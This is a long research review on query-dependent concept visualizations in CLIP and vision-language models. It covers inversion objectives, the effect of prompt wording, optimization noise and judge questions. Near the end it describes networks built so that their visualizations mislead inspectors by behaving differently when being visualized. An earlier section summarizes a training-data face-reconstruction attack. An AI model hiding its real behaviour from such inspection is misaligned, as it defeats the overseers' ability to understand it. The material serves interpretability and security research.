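# Query-dependent concept visualizations and the stability of concepts in AI models

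## Concept visualization, queries and the question of stability

A concept visualization is an image that researchers compute to see what an AI model responds to when it recognizes something, such as a dock. They start from random pixels and change them gradually until the model's output for the image is "dock". The model's internal settings stay frozen throughout. Researchers call this procedure inversion because it works backwards from an output to an input that would produce it.

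Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, did this with vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image with accompanying text and produce text. For the accompanying text, they used a question asking which of two options the image showed, a dock or something else. They then repeated the optimization with a question asking whether the image showed an instance of either option, and again with a statement that the scene corresponded to one or the other. They report that the concept's main features appear robustly, such as reflections on water for the dock.

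A person who knows what a dock is would not picture a different one because someone rephrased the question. Similarly, if the model has a single internal state that stands for docks, all three wordings should lead to it and produce similar images. But similar images would not be enough to show that such a state exists, because the runs share a model, a procedure and a built-in bias toward smooth, natural-looking pictures, and any of these could make the results look alike. Different images would also be hard to interpret, since two runs that start from different random pixels can produce different images even when the wording is the same.

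A query is the text that researchers use to elicit a concept, such as a caption, a question, a bare word or a set of contrasting prompts. A template is fixed wording with a slot for the concept's name. For example, "Does the image show an instance of ...?" can be used for both docks and obelisks. The query effect is the part of the difference between two visualizations that comes from changing the query. Optimization noise is the difference that remains when the query stays the same. It comes from the random start and from augmentations, which are the random shifts, crops and colour changes that many methods apply to the image during optimization.

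### Activations, directions and two kinds of model

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next. Most current models receive their input as tokens, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and compute one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. An activation typically holds thousands of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the activation space.

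Much research rests on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In the classic example, which uses the vectors that language models assign to words, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed displacement stood for gender. A concept direction is any direction that researchers take to stand for a concept, however they found it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three things that "linear" can mean here: a simple classifier can identify the concept from the activations, moving the activations along a direction changes the output accordingly, and the activations as a whole are sums of such directions. There are exceptions to the idea that concepts are directions, such as the days of the week, which language models seem to arrange in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation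 Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, place inside it, definition of the feature and dataset.

Two tools use this idea. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from activations to predict whether a concept applies. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to make the model express a concept. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used both on LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM with a common design. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts these into the format of language-model tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words. Probes identified which of a thousand categories a photograph belonged to about as well as dedicated image classifiers. For steering, Rajaram and colleagues averaged the activations over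 images of one category, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the activations at the image tokens. When they steered the model towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic.

CLIP, the other kind of model that matters here, produces no text at all. It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map both into a shared space. Training draws the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the captions of other images. Afterwards one can measure how well any text fits any picture by the angle between the two vectors. (The image encoder in LLaVA-NeXT is itself half of a CLIP model.)

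### The general form of an inversion

Inversions of very different models fit one formula:

x∗(q) = argminₓ [ L(f(x, q), target) + R(x) ]

Here x is the image, q is the query, and f(x, q) is the quantity the researchers measure in the frozen model when it processes both, such as the probability of the answer "dock", an activation at some layer or, with CLIP, the similarity between picture and text. The target is the value they want f to take. The loss L measures how far f is from the target, and the regularizer R penalizes images that look unnatural. "Argmin" stands for the image that makes the sum smallest. Gradient descent searches for this image by calculating how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, changing every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating.

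Without q, this is essentially the formula that Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal code for them. They stress that the problem may have no unique solution. From one code of 1,000 numbers they obtained five different reconstructions, all of which the network encodes in practically the same way. They used such samples to find which differences between images the code does not capture. For the dock, this means that two dissimilar pictures can both be correct answers to the same query.

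*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, showed that without a regularizer the optimization tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to a person. With a very strong regularizer, it becomes unclear what came from the model and what from the penalty. R also does not contain q, so it pulls the images for every wording the same way. Jain and Stergiou's objective has another such term, which draws the image towards the average internal statistics of real pictures of the target, whatever the question. Some of the agreement among their dock images may therefore come from the method.

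In the notation x∗(q), the result is a function of the query, which is easy to forget when looking at the image. The optimization yields an image for "dock" under one wording, so calling it "the model's image of a dock" assumes that the wording makes no difference.

For much of its history the method had no query q. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) looked for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit of a network, and found that most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the technique to a classifier with 1,000 classes. Each class had its own output neuron, so the method involved no wording. Much of the later work developed better regularizers. By 2026 the alternatives to optimization included searching a dataset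 for images that strongly activate a feature and steering an image generator with text prompts. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) review these alternatives and add a generator steered by the feature's own activation.

### Where the wording gets in

Visualization methods can use words as the text an image should match, as the question put to the model, in the prompts used to derive an internal vector, or as the question put to whoever judges the finished image.

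With CLIP, the query is the text to be matched. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimized images until CLIP's vector for the image aligned with its vector for a prompt such as "A successful student in university". CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so any phrase can be the query. But adding or changing a word moves the text vector, which changes the target of the optimization.

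With a VLM the query is usually a question and the target is an answer, as with the dock. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found that the question can alter the activations of the image itself, before the model extracts an answer from them. They studied two VLMs that can receive the question before the image, and trained probes to predict, from an object's image tokens alone, whether the question referred to that object. The probes did best in the middle and later layers. Their accuracy stayed at chance when the question was missing or when the text merely described the objects. Several other VLMs require the image to come first, which limits this effect, although the answer still depends on the question.

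The options that a question names may matter too. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score of a class rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. A question that offers a dock and one alternative has the same problem, because the image could succeed partly by looking unlike the alternative.

Researchers can also bypass the output and invert an internal vector. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the optimization adjusts an image until its activations at some layer point along a given concept direction. Two methods of finding the direction produced largely consistent images, but this comparison did not test the effect of wording. Although an objective of this kind contains no words, words may well have been used to derive the vector. Song and colleagues, for instance, built steering vectors by comparing the activations of the same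 object under two questions, such as one about red shapes and one about blue shapes. Different questions could have given a different vector, and so a different image when inverted.

A person or model has to judge what an optimized image shows, and the question put to that judge is not part of the formula. Kazemi and colleagues had a second CLIP model sort their student images into "man" or "woman", and it put 98% of them under "man". The model could not answer "unclear", so the question may account for part of that figure. Jain and Stergiou scored their images with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image and therefore also needs a text.

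### Three claims about what a model has

Saying that a model knows what a dock is can mean that it can answer questions about docks, that information about docks can be decoded from its activations, or that it uses one internal representation of docks across queries.

Answering is the easiest to establish, and it is compatible with considerable instability. In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs for the general properties of animal breeds and foods, giving either the name or a picture that every model had identified correctly. With pictures, the share of physical terms among the most frequent descriptions of animals rose from 16.7% to 32.8% on average, even though the questions were about the breed and not the animal in the photograph. The way a photograph framed its subject also shifted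 the descriptions significantly in 41.4% of model-breed pairings and 71.4% of model-food pairings.

A successful probe shows that the information it decodes is present in the model, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from presence alone. A weak probe doesn't settle whether the information is present either. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that described the same board in terms of "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

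The claim that a concept has a single representation across queries is stronger than either. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate the values of a concept even where no consistent direction represents them. Similarly, Rajaram and colleagues found that steering vectors derived from pictures of a category worked, but vectors derived from the category's name did no better than random ones when added at the image tokens. Although the model could handle the concept in both forms, the two were not interchangeable at those positions. Text and image representations did become more alike in deeper layers, so whether a concept has one representation may depend on the layer.

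Rewording a query and rerunning an inversion bears directly on only this claim. If both runs succeed, the model answers "dock" each time, so its ability to answer is not in doubt, and a probe might well detect docks in the activations either way. The comparison concerns whether the two wordings draw on the same representation inside the model. Different pictures do not settle this, because one representation can produce more than one kind of picture. *Feature Visualization* includes a single neuron that responds to several kinds of ball, and an ordinary optimization shows only one example at a time. Two different docks might likewise come from one representation. If they do, enough runs under a single wording should eventually produce both.

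## How the query enters a visualization

The inversion method determines where the query's wording affects the visualization, and in some pipelines the wording has an effect in several places. CLIP is the simplest case because the query itself supplies the target.

### Matching a caption in CLIP

Kazemi and colleagues started from random noise and searched for the image x that maximizes

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β‖x‖₁

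V is CLIP's image encoder, T its text encoder and p the prompt. The cosine reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A stands for random augmentations that change at every step: a rotation, a shift, a rescaling, a change of colours and, half the time, added noise. They are used because a picture of a bird still shows a bird after a slight rotation, so an image that matches the prompt in only one exact arrangement of pixels probably doesn't show what the prompt describes. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalizes noise, and the last term penalizes large pixel values. The image starts out 64 pixels wide and grows to 224 over 3,400 steps.

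The prompt appears only in T(p), so rewording it matters only as much as it changes that vector. The change can be larger or smaller than a reader would expect. When Kazemi and colleagues used the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got a picture of a big kitten chasing a small dog. They connect this with an earlier finding that shuffling the words of a sentence barely changes CLIP's score for a picture. Two sentences that describe quite different scenes can therefore be nearly the same query.

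Common templates move the vector. *DEFTS* (2026), a study of how CLIP can classify images from a few examples, compared the bare class name with "a photo of a ..." and with hand-written templates. CLIP matched photographs to the right class name more often as the templates improved. The template made much less difference when the study used the class-name vectors only to define a subspace and sorted photographs by their position within it. Apparently templates shift the individual vectors, but the set as a whole keeps most of the distinctions it can express. This is little help to an inversion, because its target is a single vector.

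Kazemi and colleagues also tested prompts that don't specify gender. Their prompt about a successful student produced men in 98 of 100 runs, but when they added "male" or "female", more than 99% of the images followed the prompt. All 100 images of a nurse showed women, as did all those of a midwife and of a kindergarten teacher, while 99 of the 100 firefighters were men. "A person with a low-paying job" produced 97 men and "A person with a high-paying job" produced 96. Unlike adding "female", changing "low" to "high" had no visible effect on gender, even though it reverses the meaning of the prompt.

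A neutral prompt has this effect because an image has to specify details that a sentence can leave out. A sentence about a student can omit gender, age and clothes, but an image has to show a particular person, and the optimization has to give every pixel a colour. The text vector does little to constrain these choices. In the CLIP models that Fort and Whitaker (2025) inverted in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, an image consists of 150,528 numbers and its vector of only 512. A great many images fit any one vector about equally well, and small differences in fit determine which one the search finds.

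These small differences exist even between texts. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) lists the cosine similarity between the CLIP vector of an occupation and the vectors of its "male" and "female" versions. For "firefighter" the values are 0.971 (male) and 0.919 (female), and for "teacher" they are 0.962 and 0.947. Of the ten occupations, only "hairdresser" is closer to its female version.

Maximization can exaggerate such a lean. Suppose the best picture of a male student scored 0.30 against the neutral prompt and the best picture of a female student scored 0.29. Sampling pictures in proportion to their scores would give a nearly even mix, but a search for the maximum would end with the man in almost every run that could reach both. Image search, which ranks existing photographs, gives a milder result. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), about 64% of the pictures returned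 in an earlier test of CLIP with gender-neutral queries were of men. The queries and pictures were different, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 98%. Still, the 98% is probably better evidence for the direction of the association than for its strength. Even the direction can depend on a few words, since "teacher" leans male in the list above but the kindergarten teacher "in the colorful classroom" came out as a woman every time.

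The gaps can be filled with content that has no obvious connection to the prompt. Kazemi and colleagues report that three inversions of "A beautiful landscape" from different starts all triggered a filter for sexual content. The twenty words closest to the prompt's vector were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but several obscenities were among the words closest to the finished image's vector. The image had moved towards the prompt in CLIP's space but had also ended up near these words. Much of this seems to depend on the training data. For the name of one actress, the filter flagged 94 of 100 images from OpenAI's original CLIP and 43 of 100 from an open version trained on a different dataset.

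Whether anything recognizable appears at all depends on the optimization. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that inverting a text in ordinary CLIP mainly produces noise, while CLIP models with special training against tiny malicious changes to their input yield clear features of the target. Fort and Whitaker got natural-looking pictures out of ordinary CLIP models by changing how the image is put together. In their method, direct ascent synthesis, the pixels are not the quantities that the optimization adjusts. The image is instead a sum of components at many resolutions:

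I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a small picture of r × r pixels, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, which the method enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps the result within the valid pixel range. All components change at once. Changing one number in a coarse component alters a large area, so broad shapes can form quickly, and the search is less likely to end in fine-grained patterns that score well but look like static. Random shifts and added noise also help. Fort and Whitaker found that neither these nor the decomposition was sufficient alone. Four runs on a volcanic eruption in Iceland, each from an independent start, produced similar plumes and general landscapes but differed in lighting and detail.

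The prompts behind such pictures are longer than their captions suggest. Fort and Whitaker maximize a weighted sum of similarities to several texts. For a gallery of 18 images, they added "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" with a weight of 0.3 to improve the look, and "multiple exposure" with a weight of −0.3 to prevent several pictures from being superimposed in one image. They also gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, because the optimization otherwise tends to write the content of the prompt into the image as words. All of this text is part of the query, so if someone compared "a dock" with "a pier" and kept the added texts, the two objectives would share three of their four texts, which could account for some of the resemblance between the images.

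### Inverting a VLM's answer

Jain and Stergiou begin with an image of random noise and a question such as "What is shown in the picture: a. tiger, or b. dog". The VLM processes the two together and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The optimization then changes the image so as to lower

γ₁ L_token + γ₂ L_features + R

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The token loss is

L_token = −log P(target | question, image)

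An answer may contain several words, as in "The image depicts a tiger lying down", so the method finds the position where the target has its highest score and computes the loss there. The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls.

The feature loss does not involve the answer. Jain and Stergiou take real photographs of the target from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and record the average μ and the spread σ of the image encoder's activations at a number of layers. The synthetic image has to come close to both:

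L_features = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(image) − μₗ(photographs)‖² + ‖σₗ(image) − σₗ(photographs)‖² )

R combines three regularizers. A patch term smooths the seams between the square patches that the encoder cuts the image into. A set of general priors penalizes noise and extreme pixel values. The last term pulls the internal statistics that the image produces in a separate image classifier towards those that real pictures produce.

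Of these terms, only the token loss contains the question. In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5, Jain and Stergiou ran the inversion with some terms left out. With the token loss alone, an image classifier's top guess was the target in 0.0% of the images. Adding the feature loss raised this to 1.66%, and the share of images with the target among the top five guesses to 35.83%. Adding the patch term, the general priors or the classifier's statistics to these two losses raised top-guess accuracy to 15.83%, 40.00% and 30.83% respectively, and the complete objective reached 41.25%. The token loss may still matter in combination with the other terms, but nearly all of the images' resemblance to their targets appears only when terms that don't depend on the question's wording are added.

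This bears on the comparison of templates, which Jain and Stergiou made for a magnetic compass and an obelisk as well as for the dock. They read the results as evidence that the method is robust to the wording. But the comparison is weak evidence about the model, because it consists of a handful of images that a reader compares by eye, with no measure of how similar they are and no standard for how similar they would have to be.

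The templates are also similar in that each names the target and a rival, so the word "dock" is already in the question and the model only has to choose between two options. Rewording the question doesn't change that choice. Changing the rival would probably be a harder test, since a picture that distinguishes a dock from an obelisk might not distinguish it from a pier.

The feature loss, which is the same under every template, is the more serious problem. Docks stand in water, so statistics from pictures of docks very likely favour watery images. A simple check would be to set γ₁ to zero, so that the model receives no question. If the reflections on water still appeared, the agreement between templates would have nothing to do with how the language model represents docks. One could also replace the photographs of docks with photographs from across ImageNet and see whether the three images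 still agree. Without such a run, we cannot tell from the comparison whether the model has one stable representation of docks or three.

Jain and Stergiou also showed that the statistics can come from generated images instead of real photographs, with little loss of quality. They prompted the image generator with "A photorealistic image of" followed by the target, so a second piece of text shapes the result, and it too is identical for every template. Their search for good weights may also add to the agreement, because they repeated it for each concept, which favours weights that make that concept recognizable.

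They also varied the length of the answer the model had to give for a goldfish, from four to seven tokens, and the images remained visually consistent. They conclude that the text supervision "primarily affects the language output, with a limited impact on visual reconstruction". If text has a limited impact on the image, an image that stays the same when the text changes is weak evidence that the concept is stable.

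Whether a numerical comparison would help depends on the measure. CLIPScore, one of the measures in the ablation, rose only from 23.54 with the token loss alone to 27.42 with the complete objective, although the classifier recognized none of the images in the first case and two fifths in the second. A score that differs so little between failures and successes could easily miss a difference between two docks.

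The only VLM inversion study with quantitative results for different question wordings comes from privacy research. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the faces in a model's training data. They trained VLMs to name 530 people in response to the question "Who is the person in the image?". The attack then searches the outputs of a face-only image generator for a face that makes the model produce a given name. The search gives more weight to the parts of the name for which the model relies more on the image.

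For LLaVA-1.6, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the attack with two other questions. A second AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the results with real photographs and found the right person in 61.01% of cases for the original question, 59.08% for "What is the person's name in the image?" and 59.98% for "Who is the man/woman in the photo?". These differences may be noise, because the standard deviation across three runs with different random seeds was 0.93 percentage points. A face classifier had the right person among its top five guesses in 66.16% of cases for the original question and in 64.62% and 64.25% for the others, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.13 points. These differences seem more likely to be real, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the effect is real, it is small, and the attack works best with the wording used in training.

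Nguyen and colleagues describe their attack as robust to changes of prompt, and a loss of two points hardly matters to an attacker. But this robustness does not show that concepts are stable. Their figures measure how often the face is recognizable as the right person, and two questions could score equally well but produce faces that differ in pose, age or expression. The generator also guarantees that every result is a natural-looking face. In addition, a person's name is an unusual concept, because it has one correct referent and the model had learned it from a single question.

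Work on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes meant to mislead a model, gives some reason to expect larger effects. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) reports that adversarial images made by straightforward methods transfer only to a limited extent from one prompt to another. These images carry no visible concept, so the result is weak evidence at best. An easy test would be to optimize an image of a dock under one question and then ask the model about the finished image with another. No inversion study published in 2026 or earlier seems to have measured how similar the images from different wordings are.

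### Matching an internal vector

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) inverted internal vectors that represent single words or short phrases. They took the activation that a word such as "Jupiter" produces at some layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open VLM from Google with 34 layers. They then synthesized an image that produces a similar activation at the same layer. If another model recognizes Jupiter in the image, the text vector must have contained something that Gemma also uses for images.

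The query's wording enters a visualization when Wybitul and colleagues obtain the concept's vector. They give the model the bare word, formatted as a user's message, and average the activations at the word's tokens. They adapted this procedure from Lindsey (2026), who added vectors to the activations of Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether the models could report an injected concept. Lindsey used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and read the activation at the last token before the model's reply.

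The two procedures differ in both the wording and the position where they read the activation. Wybitul and colleagues changed the position because they were interested in early layers, where information about a word has mostly not yet spread to later tokens. Lindsey found injection most effective about two thirds of the way through the model, where this is no longer a problem. A vector from the last token may also reflect what the model is about to say about the word. If the two vectors produced different images, it would be unclear whether the phrase "Tell me about" or the reading position caused the difference. A cleaner comparison would read the activation at the word in both cases and change only the text before it.

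Both procedures subtract a baseline, the average activation for many other words in the same format. Wybitul and colleagues use 100 words, from "gondola" to "knowledge". Without this step, what all inputs have in common would dominate the cosine and every concept would look much the same. The subtraction also removes part of the effect of the wording, as a little algebra shows. For a template t and a word w, one can split the activation into four parts:

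a(t, w) = c + m(t) + s(w) + i(t, w)

Here c is common to all inputs, m(t) is what the template adds whatever the word, s(w) is what the word adds whatever the template, and i(t, w) is what remains, the part that depends on the combination. Subtracting the average over the baseline words in the same template leaves

[s(w) − average s] + [i(t, w) − average i(t, ·)]

Both c and m(t) have dropped out. If "Tell me about" added the same vector to every word, it would not change the result. The query can affect the result only through the way a template interacts with a particular word, as when a phrase makes "spring" mean a season rather than a coil. The CLIP and question-based methods above lack this safeguard. However, the vector now depends on the choice of baseline words, because it represents how "dock" differs from their average. Steering vectors built from contrasting prompts depend on their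 prompts in a similar but more complicated way.

Wybitul and colleagues chose the bare word partly to keep prompt-specific artefacts out of the vector. But a bare word is also a choice of wording, and some words need a tag to make their meaning clear, such as "spring (season)" and "music (subject)" in their list. The list also contains five emotions in two forms, such as "anger" and "angry person". In the early layers, the judge recognized 30–60% of the images for the plain emotions and around 25% for the "person" versions. This is the closest the study comes to comparing wordings, but an angry person is not quite the same concept as anger, and with five items in each group the difference could be due to chance.

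On the image side, the model has one activation for each patch of the picture, and the method has to condense these into a single vector:

rep(image) = Σᵢ αᵢ (pᵢ − b)

pᵢ is the activation of patch i, and b is the average patch activation for a plain grey image, which plays the same role as the baseline for words. The weights αᵢ are larger for patches near the centre and for patches whose activation already resembles the concept vector. The centring encourages one object in the middle of the picture in place of scattered fragments, and it relaxes as the optimization proceeds. Because the weights depend on the concept vector, the wording acts twice here. It sets the target and also determines which parts of the image count towards reaching it.

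Direct ascent synthesis produces the image. It starts from a grey square of 448 × 448 pixels, adds components at many resolutions from 8 × 8 upwards, and adjusts them for 600 steps to raise the cosine between rep(image) and the concept vector. Random shifts and noise again help reduce patterns that raise the cosine only in one exact position.

Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven layers. They showed the images to GPT-5, which had no part in the optimization, told it the category, such as "animal", and asked it to name what it saw. At layer 1, it recognized more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons. Recognition reached around 25% in the early layers for cities, objects, sports and school subjects. It stayed near zero at all seven layers for famous people, nationalities and tasks such as "translating".

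The success at layer 1 is surprising, because earlier studies had found that representations of text and images converge only in the middle and later layers. It also contrasts with the finding of Rajaram and colleagues that steering vectors from a category's name did no better than random ones at the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT. However, the two tests used different models and have different requirements. Steering works only if the later layers respond to the added vector as they would to a picture. The synthesis only requires that some images lie closer to the word's vector than others and that the search can find them. A partial overlap between the text and image representations might be enough for that.

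At layers 15 and 20 of Gemma, recognition dropped sharply for nearly every category that had done well, and it recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. Wybitul and colleagues ran several checks and found evidence against the explanation that the model has no shared representation of, say, a giraffe in its middle layers. The drop remained when they replaced the weighted sum of patches with a plain average, so the weights did not cause it. It did not occur in InternVL 3 8B, another VLM, although they tested that model only on animals.

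The most informative check, which involved no synthesis, compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and with white noise. In most of Gemma's layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, however, both words were closer to white noise than to any photograph, so an optimization that follows the cosine there will drift towards something like noise. Representing each photograph by its single best-matching patch, instead of the combined vector, matched the words to the right fruit in every layer, though by a narrower margin in the middle ones. The information was still present in individual patches, and the problem was how the method combined them.

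A failed inversion therefore does not show that the concept is absent. The search may have missed a suitable image, the vector may come from the wrong position, or the regularization may exclude the form that the concept takes in the model. Wybitul and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the alignment between text and images. The same limit applies when comparing wordings. If "dock" produces a recognizable picture and "Tell me about docks" does not, the second wording may have led to a different representation, or only to one that is harder to invert with this method.

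Many of the images contain only written words describing the concept and no picture of it, as in the CLIP experiments. This happens from layer 1 onwards, though Wybitul and colleagues did not count how often. It is of some interest because the model processes letters in a picture quite differently from typed text, yet evidently connects the two very early. But such images are of little use as visualizations of a concept, since a picture of the word "Paris" does not show which sights the model associates with the city. They are also the extreme case of dependence on the query, because a synonym would presumably put different letters in the picture even if the model represented both words in almost the same way. Suppressing the letters with a negative prompt, as Fort and Whitaker did in CLIP, would add another text to the objective.

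### The question put to the judge

The recognition rates above depend on GPT-5 having been told the category. Wybitul and colleagues also asked it what was in the image without naming the category. Both times, they collected ten one-word answers per image, and a smaller model decided whether each answer matched the concept. The images were the same, so any difference between the two sets of rates comes from the judge and its question.

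| Category | Early layers, category given | Early layers, no category given |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40–50%, slightly more at layer 1 | about 45% at layers 1 and 5 |
| Seasons | 50–75% | almost none |
| Activities | 40–50% | 15% at layer 1, 30% at layer 10 |
| Emotions | 30–60% | almost none |
| Objects | around 25% | 25% at layers 1 and 5, 40% at layer 10 |
| Cities | around 25% | 15% at layers 5 and 10 |
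| Famous people, nationalities, language tasks | near zero | almost none |

Only animals do well under both questions. Wybitul and colleagues argue that the images for the other categories contain the right content but are not crisp enough for an unguided guess. They add that guessing cannot explain the rates with a hint, since most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. That is convincing for animals and activities, but less so for seasons, since there are only four. A judge that picked a season at random would be right a quarter of the time, and a vague impression of snow or yellow leaves would help it do much better. There aren't many common emotions either. Seasons and emotions are among the most successful categories with the hint, but they almost never succeed without it.

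Part of the gap may come from the open question rather than from image quality. If people see a snowy field and have to say in one word what is in the picture, they will say "snow" or "field", and hardly ever "winter". The open question calls for an object, while a season is a property of a whole scene. For such concepts, the strict test may give scores that are too low, just as the lenient test gives scores that are too high.

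The hint does not always help. Objects at layer 10 did better without it, and so did animals in the late layers, where the reported rates are 35–40% without the hint and roughly 15–25% with it. There were only ten animals, so two or three images could account for the difference. Naming the category may also have pushed GPT-5 towards more typical members of it. Among objects and cities, the successes without a hint were often images with writing in them. GPT-5 can identify a camera by reading the word "camera", so some of the apparent visual recognition in these rows is reading.

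Human viewers would give a third set of figures. Wybitul and colleagues note that people could not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. They are asking whether text and images are aligned inside Gemma, and recognition by any independent model is enough for that. It is not enough for someone who wants to look at a picture and learn what a model associates with a word.

When researchers compare wordings, the question they ask the judge can hide or exaggerate the query's effect. Suppose one query for "dock" yields a wooden jetty and another a container port. A judge that has to choose between a dock and an obelisk will answer "dock" both times, and the queries will seem to produce the same result. Asked for one word without a hint, the same judge may well say "jetty" and "port", and both images will count as failures. Nguyen and colleagues avoided naming the target by showing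 their judge four real photographs of the person and asking whether the reconstruction depicted the same individual. That works for faces because the question has a correct answer. For a dock, the choice of reference photographs would determine in advance what a dock should look like. Comparing the two images directly requires no label or reference, but it does require an estimate of how much images differ when the query stays the same.

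## Separating the query's effect from the noise of the optimization

Two optimization runs can produce different pictures of a concept even when the model represents it identically in both, because many images produce the same output and each run stops at one of them. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that share a CLIP vector as a region where recognizable pictures lie next to noise-like patterns. Which kind a run finds depends largely on how it builds the image.

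### Why one query gives many images

The regularizer affects what a visualization shows as well as how clean it looks. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note that earlier methods tended to fill a picture with repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They reduced the repetition by first producing a blurry object in the middle and then updating the central pixels more often than those at the edge. The number of ostriches in such a picture therefore reflects the regularizer more than the network. In *"I know it when I see it"*, Offert (2017) calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone has looked at it. He suggests showing many images of a state rather than one.

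A concept can also have several facets, which is what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call the different types of image that activate one neuron. The facets of a neuron that detects grocery stores include rows of fruit, a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. To visualize each facet separately, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters according to the network's activations. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimization from this blurred average instead of from noise. For the same bell pepper neuron, one start produced a single red pepper and another produced green peppers on the plant.

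They also started from blends of two photographs that belonged to different facets. The result usually showed one facet or the other, rarely a mixture, so a small change in the starting image can change the whole result. Some facets were hard to reach. A search that started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper. Perhaps whole peppers are so common in the training data that most starting images lead to them, or perhaps the network never learned to connect the stuffing with the class. For one neuron in a hidden layer, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog.

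Even many runs under one wording may not show every kind of dock. Erhan and colleagues found that most random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and starts from random noise may tend to lead to the most common facet. If so, ten similar images from ten random starts would understate how many kinds of image the query accepts. If a second wording led the search to another facet, the change would look large compared with the variation between runs, even though both facets belonged to the same representation. One precaution is to add other starting images, such as blurred photographs, and to use the same set of starts for every wording.

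### How much a visualization reveals about a network

Even a picture that comes out the same in every run may be a poor guide to the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by building networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they respond to photographs. They started from Inception-V1, an image classifier, and a unit F that responds to feathers. They wanted a new unit A that would respond to feathers in photographs but look like a donut detector when visualized. For this they needed the existing donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that an optimization is producing. Two intermediate units combine these signals:

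B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and C equals F. During a visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and B equals D. The optimization therefore receives a signal only from the donut unit. The two cases are easy to distinguish because a visualization starts as noise and never resembles a photograph during the optimization, and E was correct 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer and gave each unit the visualization of another. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the picture.

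Their other method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce and dominate above them. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, another common classifier, then had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change. The method also worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, where it lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

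Ordinary networks contain no such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each and measured the rank correlation between activations at each layer. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. A visualization and a photograph of the same class scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose in the last third.

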